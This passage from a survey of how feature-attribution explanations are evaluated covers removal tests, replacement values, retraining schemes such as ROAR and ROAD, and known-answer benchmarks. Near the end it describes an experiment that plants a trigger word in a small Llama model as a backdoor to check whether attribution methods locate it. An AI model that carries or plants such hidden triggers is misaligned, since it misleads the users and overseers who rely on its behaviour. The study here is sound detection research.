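Other researchers treat the disagreement as a defect to repair. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, observe that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the words in the top set alike, even if the explanation scored one far above the rest. Their soft versions remove part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to its attribution. They compare the metrics by diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a real method's attribution above random numbers.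 Soft comprehensiveness scored 0.529 against 0.394 for the original, and soft sufficiency 0.462 against 0.349. Both gains are clear, but picking at random would score 0.5, so only soft comprehensiveness beat chance. Diagnosticity also can't show whether order A or order B is right, because a metric may separate both from noise and still measure the wrong thing.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) put ten metrics into one framework, including deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and a version of infidelity, and describe an explanation that would be optimal on all ten at once. They propose it as a substitute for the missing ground truth. This explanation is an attribution whose scores, summed within each subset of features, correlate with the changes in output from removing those subsets as strongly as any attribution's could, for any collection of subsets. They show that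 such an attribution must rank subsets in the order of their effects, and that removing features in the order it gives produces the best result on the metrics that use only rankings.

Their proposition assumes that such an attribution exists, but none does for the three-feature model. Removing x₃ alone lowers the output by 0.2 and removing x₂ alone lowers it by 0, so x₃ must have a higher attribution than x₂. Removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1.0, while removing x₁ and x₃ together lowers it by only 0.2. Since x₁ is in both pairs, x₂ must also have a higher attribution than x₃, which contradicts the first condition.

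The conclusion fails for this model too. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ has the insertion curve 0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2, with an area of 2.8, the highest that any order can reach. Its deletion curve is 1.2, 1.2, 1.0, 0, also with an area of 2.8, which is the worst possible. Once x₁ is in place, x₂ adds nothing, so the best order for insertion is a poor one for deletion. When the contributions of features simply add up, one order is best for both metrics, but then the choice of metric hardly matters.

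As well as arguing from theory, Guo and colleagues generated explanations with existing methods, discarded near-duplicates and any that fell below a cutoff on any of the ten metrics, and trained a network to imitate the rest. Later in training they shifted the goal towards maximising the correlation directly. On all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tables, the trained network had the best or joint-best average rank over the ten metrics. Its average ranks lay between 1.8 and 4.4, where an explanation that came first on every metric would have 1. The network is therefore a good compromise among the ten metrics, which may well be useful to someone with no particular question in mind. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, rather than looking for a single best explanation.

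The ranks are also hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness, because Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to select the training material and to judge the result. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite earlier work that illustrates the risk. That work maximised the score of a removal test directly and obtained removal sequences that changed the prediction as much as possible but no longer described how the model behaves.

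## What to put in place of a removed input

An image network needs a brightness for every pixel, so a tester who removes a pixel has to supply another value. Grey squares and patches of noise rarely occur in training photographs, so images containing them are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. If the score for "dog" drops after the tester greys out the dog's face, the network may have lost its evidence, or its scores may be unreliable for such images. The central objection to removal tests is that a drop in the score does not show which explanation is correct.

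The replacement value can also reverse a ranking. In the three-feature model, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2·x₃, order A removes x₃, x₁, x₂ and order B removes x₁, x₂, x₃. With zero as the replacement, B had the lower (better) deletion area, 2.0 against 2.6. The table shows the same test with 0.5 as the replacement.

| Order | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
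| A | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.35 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.55 |

A now wins because two values of 0.5 still add up to 1, so the first term never falls and the output drops only by the 0.1 from x₃. The winner changes at a replacement value of 0.375.

Part of the conflict comes from testing an explanation with a replacement value it did not use. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave order B because they started from zero. If they started from 0.5, both would give (0, 0, 0.1), which puts x₃ first, as in order A. A tester could replace removed inputs with the explanation's starting value, but would then have no neutral value for comparing two methods with different starting values, or for testing the gradient, which has no starting value.

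### A different winner for each value

Such a reversal can occur even when no features substitute for each other. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, find one in linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Setting a feature to zero lowers the score by its weight times its value, so gradient times input gives the best deletion order, as do occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE. If the test adds random noise to the feature instead, only the weight matters. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal.

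Their proof has a sign error. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and removing features in the gradient's order gives the worst deletion area. The conclusion holds if the test subtracts the noise. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 1), setting a feature to zero lowers f by 0.3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, while subtracting 0.5, the average of the noise, lowers it by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The best explanation therefore changes with the removal method, even though the features do not interact.

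For trained networks, Picard and colleagues tested eleven replacements, including black, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but they argue that this is due to a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so its early steps use very unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, images. They measured how unfamiliar each image was by comparing the network's internal activations for it with those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion therefore mainly rewards methods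 that quickly make the image familiar again.

This supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*, but deletion is also the metric whose ranking depends most on the replacement. Picard and colleagues subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area for twelve methods and ten replacements, and the ranking still changed with the replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same difference as its faithfulness score, but computes it with two replacements and measures how much the choice matters, so readers can at least see whether a method's lead depends on it.

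Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information while keeping the image close to the network's training data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. Those that lowered the network's scores most also moved the images furthest from the training data. Their ResNet-50 also confidently classified most images made up only of replacement values, so an image that looks empty to people may not be empty to a network.

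A generative model could fill the gap with realistic content, but that content may restore the evidence the test is supposed to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow. The generative model fills the marked region with more snow, so the network's score hardly changes and the explanation appears wrong. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a harder case, a network that detects traces left by image generators. Filling a region with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, adds those traces to the image.

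*Back to the Baseline* computes a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts the image to bring the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for real images. If the activations reach zero, the last layer's output depends only on its fixed offsets. This image gave a better compromise between removing information and staying familiar to the network than the other replacements did. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. It also aims for zero activations only on the complete replacement image, whereas most steps of a removal test combine parts of that image with parts of the photograph. A better compromise is also not enough to show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is right.

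### Retraining on the altered images

An older answer was to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour of the dataset.
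3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution method.

They used three datasets: ImageNet (general photographs), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They ranked pixels in 18 ways and tested both removing the top pixels and keeping them instead, which produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

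The strongest argument for retraining came from a control that ranked pixels at random. On ImageNet, the original network had an accuracy of 76.7%. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task therefore remained in the images, so the original network's drop to 0.5% was poor evidence that it had been removed.

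The table gives the model's accuracy on ImageNet after the top 90% of pixels are removed and the model is retrained. The Sobel filter, a second control, marks edges in the image without using the network. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but drops negative signals at each ReLU on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

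| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4% |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking across the three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better, despite the extra computation needed to average 15 maps. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin. Squaring a single map gave only a small improvement, so squaring alone does not explain their success.

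Retraining means that the test measures a different network from the one the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. The drop is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a pixel can carry information about the class that the original network never used, and removing it can still lower the accuracy of a new network that would have learned to use it. ROAR is therefore better for finding which pixels are informative in the dataset than which ones a particular network relies on.

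Redundant features cause the opposite error. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only one of them. A correct explanation identifies that column, but when it is removed, the retrained model uses the other and loses no accuracy. The explanation then scores no better than one that identifies a useless column. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are removed. This can reveal redundancy, but the correct explanation still gets no credit for identifying the right copy.

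Their artificial example shows that retraining can stop a bad ranking of features from looking like a good one. They gave a linear model 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell early without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the original network and correct its outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear adjustment to the raw class scores to counter the bias that masked inputs cause. The paper reports that this was enough in its experiments, but that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. The corrected scores differ slightly from the original network's, but this is a much smaller change than training a new network.

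### The shape of the mask

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task where the two classes are object on the left and object on the right. A good explanation marks the object, and the test greys it out. The retrained network can still classify every image correctly from which side is grey, so the good explanation appears worthless.

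They describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that the retrained network can use. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information about the class in the image once the mask is known. The second term is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the filled pixels are easy to recognise, the whole mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

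The effect was large on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. When the fill was a fixed colour, another network could distinguish filled pixels from original ones almost without error.

Their solution is a fill that is harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to spot exact averages. This noisy linear fill made the results of different test procedures agree much more closely. The table gives rank correlations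 between the orderings of eight attribution methods.

| Procedures compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

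Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the ranking. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per attribution method, against 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware. ROAD also tests the original network, which removes one of the main objections to ROAR. But agreement between procedures does not prove that any of them is right, since they may share an error. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement between the two removal orders may not be desirable, because a method could be particularly good at finding unimportant pixels.

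The procedures share an error that depends on how scattered the mask is. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours nearly restores an isolated missing pixel but leaves the middle of a large hole blurred. A method that marks compact regions therefore removes more information than one that marks scattered pixels, regardless of which pixels the network uses.

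Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this by altering finished attribution maps with either a blur or a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation has access to the network, so by the data processing inequality neither can add information about the network to the map. Yet the altered maps tended to get better scores. Each test made 81 comparisons per operation, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels.

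| Test | Better score after blurring | Better score after the maximum filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts alone don't prove that the tests are wrong. The theorem limits how much information a map contains, but an explanation can also improve by presenting the same information better. For example, decoding a scrambled map would add no information but would clearly improve the explanation. Blurring might similarly help by reducing noise that had hidden the pixels the network uses.

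Two other results avoid this problem. Song and colleagues compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same area, neither of which depends on the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, networks retrained with half of each image removed reached 71% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, accuracy was 62% and 5%. Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which the label equals pixel 1 and pixel 2 is irrelevant. A map that always ranks pixel 1 first gets a perfect ROAR score, even for a model that relies on pixel 2.

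Across the attribution methods, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. This casts doubt on the 2018 ranking. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of those two methods' large lead may therefore come from the shape of their masks. A random rectangle would have been a more demanding control than random pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks next to ROAR and ROAD scores, and do not reject either benchmark.

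### Shifting features instead of erasing them

The last two remedies change features without blanking them out. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that ROAR removes each pixel completely or not at all. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. The retrained model's accuracy then falls only after ROAR has removed both pixels, so attributions of (1, 2) and (2, 1) get the same score. The result also depends on the coordinates, because if a single coordinate described the same difference, removing it would be enough to lower accuracy.

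GOAR treats the attribution v as a direction and shifts the whole input x the opposite way, to x − v. The shifted image may contain visible traces of v, and a retrained network could learn the class from them. GOAR therefore adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to make the image resemble the training data again. It then retrains the classifier and counts every example it gets wrong at any strength of shift.

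In an artificial dataset with 64 features, Park and colleagues mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's scores got worse as the noise increased, while those of ROAR and ROAD did not change. Park and colleagues also used tabular data, with attributions from interpretable models as the reference. On the Adult dataset, the overlap between a method's top features and the reference ones correlated at 0.97 with GOAR's score and at −0.75 with ROAR's. On image datasets, every attribution method did worse than random under ROAR and ROAD, but GOAR's scores separated the methods.

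GOAR thus fixes the all-or-nothing removal, but it still tests a retrained network and also needs a diffusion model. Without the diffusion step, all the methods again scored below random. GOAR may also favour gradients, because it subtracts the attribution from the input. This makes sense if the attribution is a direction in which the input can move, as a gradient is, but a Shapley value is a share of the output and has different units. The artificial test was designed so that the correct answer was the gradient's direction. Logistic regression, one of the interpretable models that can supply the reference attributions, has a gradient proportional to its coefficients. Park and colleagues accept removing pixels when the aim is only to rank them.

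*AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) keeps the original network and replaces removed features with adversarial values instead of empty ones. It first makes an adversarial copy of the input by changing all the features in ten small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. It limits the size of the change but makes it large enough for accuracy on the complete copy to fall to about the level of guessing. To remove a feature, AIM replaces its value with the one from this copy. It removes the features ranked most important first, repeats the test with the least important first, and measures the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area means a better explanation.

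AIM was compared with zeroing and with an adapted version of ROAD's fill on nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings (EEG). In all six domains examined, AIM ranked a different explanation method first from the other two. On images the difference was trivial, with an area of 0.538 for AIM's top method and 0.533 for Grad-CAM, which ranked first under the other two. The difference was much larger on spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. The plain gradient ranked first with the ROAD-style fill, at 0.657, but scored only 0.003 under AIM, where a random ranking scored 0.001.

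A random ranking should give an area of zero, so it can be used to check the replacement itself. AIM stayed between 0.000 and 0.003 in all six domains, while the ROAD-style fill reached 0.088 on spectrograms and zeroing reached 0.126 on time windows in EEG recordings. On images, zeroing did about as well as AIM. Hsieh and colleagues also compared the rankings from the two removal orders in 48 combinations of dataset, network and domain. The two rankings agreed best under AIM in 30 of them, but on ImageNet they agreed better under the ROAD-style fill for all three networks.

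AIM therefore reduces one measurable bias without retraining, but its choice of replacement still favours some methods. In a linear classifier with two classes and a separate limit on the change to each feature, the adversarial steps push every feature to its limit in whichever direction lowers the classifier's score. Replacing a feature then lowers the score by a fixed amount times the size of the feature's weight, so the absolute gradient is by construction the best possible explanation under AIM. The results fit this pattern. In four of the five audio and EEG domains, the method that scored best under AIM used the gradient's size and ignored its sign. AIM is a reasonable test of which features make the network vulnerable to small harmful changes, but a feature can be important to an output without being the easiest one to attack.

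## Tests in which the right explanation is known

In a known-answer test, the tester builds the network or the data so that the features the network uses are known beforehand, rather than inferred from its outputs as in a removal test. The tester then checks whether an explanation method finds those features. Researchers test circuits and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same way, on models built for the purpose, and in some experiments they ask people to find a planted fault.

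The strength of such a test depends on where the right explanation comes from. A researcher who sets the weights by hand knows for certain what the network computes. A network trained on data in which only one feature predicts the class almost has to use that feature, though nobody can be sure exactly how. An outline that a person draws around an object in a photograph is only a guess about what the network uses.

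### Weights set by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow from software engineering the idea of a unit test, a small test that checks one behaviour at a time. Most of their tests pair artificial data with a network whose weights they set themselves. The simplest network returns a weighted sum of ten inputs, so the expected attribution of each input is its weight times its value. Every method they tried produced these attributions exactly or very nearly so.

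Their conflicting-features test is harder. It has ten ordinary inputs, each with a partner that can cancel its effect. They give the example of a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but it means much less if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

One pair is enough to show how the test works. Let x be the ordinary input and c its partner, and let

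f = ReLU(x − Kc)

with K a large number. With x = 1, the output is 1 when c is 0 and 0 when c is 1. At the input (1, 1), Lee and colleagues' rule sets c to zero first and then x, and credits each with the change:

attribution of c = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = −1

attribution of x = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1

Gradient times input gives (0, 0) here, because the ReLU is off and small changes have no effect. Integrated gradients also gives (0, 0), because the ReLU stays off all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Shapley values average over both orders of adding the inputs and give 0.5 to x and −0.5 to c, which is half right.

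The table shows the mean squared difference from the expected attributions, averaged over five runs, so lower values are better. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, passes differences from a reference input back through the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does. The "trained" columns give results for ordinary networks that learned the same task from data.

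| Method | Conflict, hand-set | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-set | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

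On the hand-set conflict network, the three gradient-based methods have the same error, and sampled Shapley values have a much lower error. KernelSHAP has the highest error, although it estimates the same quantity as the sampling method. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its linear fit, but too few samples seems a likelier cause, because with enough samples that fit gives exact Shapley values for any model.

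The interaction test reverses the result. In this test, c changes the weight of x, as when salary counts for more in one age group than in another. Suppose the weight is 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1, so the output f(x, c) is 3 at (1, 1). This time the rule sets x to zero first, so it credits x with f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 3 and c with f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0. Shapley values credit x with 2 and c with 1, which the test counts as an error.

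The two tests remove the features in opposite orders, and the order affects which attributions count as correct. If the conflict test also set x to zero first, both expected attributions would be 0, and the gradient-based methods would be exactly right. Setting the weights by hand therefore determines what the network computes, but not how to divide credit between features that act together. The tests are most convincing when an attribution is wrong under every reasonable rule for dividing credit.

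One of the tests revealed a mistake in how Captum, a popular software library, implemented DeepLIFT. Some of the test's inputs add the same amount to every class score, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero.

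Another test doesn't seem to measure what it is meant to, which is whether methods give credit to a feature whose value of zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero. Its expected attribution is the change in output when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that is already zero has an expected attribution of zero. Shapley sampling and LIME got perfect scores even though they also use zero as the replacement value and so would give such a feature no credit.

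Researchers can also set weights by hand for image networks. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a seven-layer network that recognises small pixel patterns and assigns classes by logical rules, such as "this pattern is in one of these two positions but not both". They worked out each pixel's contribution from the weights and scored 14 methods against it. On their combined score, where 1 is perfect, integrated gradients got 0.94, gradient times input 0.90, Grad-CAM 0.46 and LIME 0.41. They caution that the black starting image used by integrated gradients suits classes defined by the presence of a pattern.

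The individual failures are more informative than the ranking. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, including copies in the wrong position, which the later layers ignored. One class required a pattern to be absent from four positions, and no method fully showed this. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at a conference in August 2026, extends the approach to a vision transformer, a network that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. It reports both failures and also finds that methods explain nonlinear relationships incorrectly and are not equally accurate for pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it.

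### Data that leave the network little choice

Networks with weights set by hand are small and unusual, so the alternative is to train an ordinary network on data that restrict what it can use. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,000 training images of 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because a computer draws the birds, a tester can remove the beak and show the background behind it. Many training images also lack some parts, so a bird without a beak is familiar to the network. This avoids the main problem with removal tests on photographs, which is that the altered images differ from those the network was trained on.

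The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. Completeness measures whether the explanation marks the parts the network needs and leaves out the rest. Correctness measures whether the attributions rank the parts in the same order as the drops in the class score when each part is removed alone. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different classes mark different parts. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method. The table gives the overall scores of four methods on the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer.

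| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Integrated gradients is consistently good, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the network. BagNet, a network designed to process small patches of the image separately, achieved the highest score, 0.90, with its built-in explanation.

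The correctness scores are rank correlations rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. On ResNet-50, the four methods in the table scored between 0.54 and 0.59, which corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.08 to 0.18. Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of every method they examined, but add that an attribution map may be too simple a description of the network. The test may also account for some of the low scores. A few parts can be enough to identify a species, so the two-bell problem can arise here too. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

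*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends this design to silhouettes, time series and tables. It distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model, and measures the second by intervening on the inputs. Even an inaccurate model can therefore serve as a test case. But the rule for tables favours gradient-based methods, because it lowers a feature by one of 100 small steps and records the change in output, which is close to the gradient times a constant. A Shapley value measures something different and would score lower as a result.

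In a third design, the network answers questions about a scene. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-drawn scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object holds the answer, and another question about the same scene can make a different object relevant. Their main score is

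mass accuracy = attribution inside the object ÷ attribution in the whole image

A second score, rank accuracy, is the fraction of the K top-ranked pixels that lie inside the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored ten methods and one variant on those answers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, scored best.

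| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

This contradicts ROAR's results, in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Arras and colleagues suspect that ROAR's retraining produces a network too different from the original. There are also reasons to be cautious about their own ranking. They tuned each method's settings on the same questions they used for scoring, and the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black starting image. Samek, a coauthor, also helped invent LRP, one of the methods they ranked.

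Grad-CAM came last here, although it scored highest of the four methods on VGG16 in FunnyBirds. Object size probably explains part of the difference, because a coarse heatmap extends past the edges of a small object. For large target objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose to 0.55.

None of this proves that the network uses only the target object. For example, it might infer a shape from a shadow, which the outlines exclude. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object, and the scores of the best methods hardly changed. This check is sensible, but it relies on the same explanation methods that the benchmark is supposed to judge.

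*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and argues that networks with about 99% accuracy must be using the shapes. This argument is reasonable if the backgrounds are unrelated to the classes, but it doesn't show which part of a shape a network uses.

Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three gradient-based methods placed 94% to 96% of their attribution inside the shape. When some shapes usually came with particular backgrounds, so the background helped identify the shape, the share fell to between 50% and 53%, while the networks' average accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. The same methods placed less attribution inside the shape because the networks had learned to use the background.

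### Outlines drawn by people

Many benchmarks that use ordinary photographs treat an object's outline as the right answer, although the tester cannot control the backgrounds. The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the outline. Overlap scores apply a cutoff to turn the heatmap into a region, then measure how much that region overlaps the outline.

pointing game = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

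overlap (intersection over union) = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one region

Suppose a husky fills 40 of the 100 patches in a photograph, and a network recognises it from the 10 patches that show its face. A perfect explanation scores a hit in the pointing game, but its overlap is only 10/40, or 0.25. A less accurate map that covers the whole dog would get 1. If the network relies on the snow instead, as in the earlier husky example, a perfect explanation misses in the pointing game and has an overlap of 0. In either case, a procedure that ignored the network and outlined the dog would get the top score on both tests. Arras and colleagues note that even pointing at the centre of every photograph does well, because the object is usually there.

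These scores therefore measure the network and the explanation method together. A high score suggests that the network uses the object and the method shows this, although a method that just finds objects would score equally well. A low score can mean that the network doesn't use the object or that the method fails to show that it does.

An earlier medical benchmark has the same ambiguity. According to *AutoSIGHT* (Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka, 2025), it compared seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM located signs of disease better than the others, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts. The methods may have misrepresented what the networks used, or the networks may have relied on things that no radiologist would mark, such as a tube left in place by earlier treatment. Both problems would matter to a doctor, but they need different fixes, and comparing the heatmaps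 with experts' markings cannot distinguish between them.

Researchers still use both kinds of test. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new concept-based method on FunnyBirds and also on how well its maps match object outlines. The method selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object. For the network that recognises huskies by snow, it might discard "snow" before producing any explanation, and it would score higher on the outline test as a result.

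### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to known-answer tests is that purpose-built networks and artificial data differ from the ones people want to explain. Lee and colleagues concede that results on hand-set networks may not reflect how methods perform in the real world. The usual reply is that if a method fails these tests, there is no reason to trust it when the right explanation is unknown.

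Lee and colleagues' own table supports the objection more than the reply, because the results for integrated gradients with hand-set weights did not carry over to trained networks. On the conflict test with hand-set weights, integrated gradients had about three times the error of sampled Shapley values, but the two methods were level on trained networks. On the interaction test, integrated gradients was perfect with hand-set weights but only about level with Shapley values after training. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads a conflict over many units, so some of the gradient survives. The trained networks had also learned the tasks imperfectly, so the expected attributions are only approximate for them.

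A failure in one of these tests is stronger evidence about ordinary networks when its cause is known and would be present in them too. Grad-CAM gives each grid of activations a single weight, so it cannot separate two copies of a pattern that appear in the same grid. This follows from its formula and will happen in any network whose later layers treat positions differently. A success doesn't give the same assurance, because the test may have left out whatever would have made the method fail. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on natural images.

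A test on language models strengthens the objection. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions always did so. One kept its other abilities and solved 51% of a set of maths problems, about the same as the original model. The other, trained more aggressively, solved only 8%. The scores below measure how much of the attribution fell on the trigger word.

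| Method | Version that kept its abilities | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one word or word piece at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, so in this case the comparison between them also held in the version closer to an ordinary language model. However, no method scored high in that version. Even the best one assigned little of the credit to the trigger word, although the word reliably determined the answer.

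## Dependence on the model, stability and simplicity

Known-answer tests need specially built networks or data, but researchers also score explanation methods on ordinary networks, where the right explanation is unknown. They check whether an explanation changes when the network's weights change, how much it changes when the input changes slightly, or how few features it marks. An explanation can score perfectly on any of these checks and still be wrong about the network.

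### Scrambling the network

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two randomisation tests. With Φ for the attribution, f for the trained network and f′ for a scrambled one, both tests compute

similarity = ρ( Φ(f, x), Φ(f′, x) )

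where ρ measures how alike two maps are. Low similarity is good.

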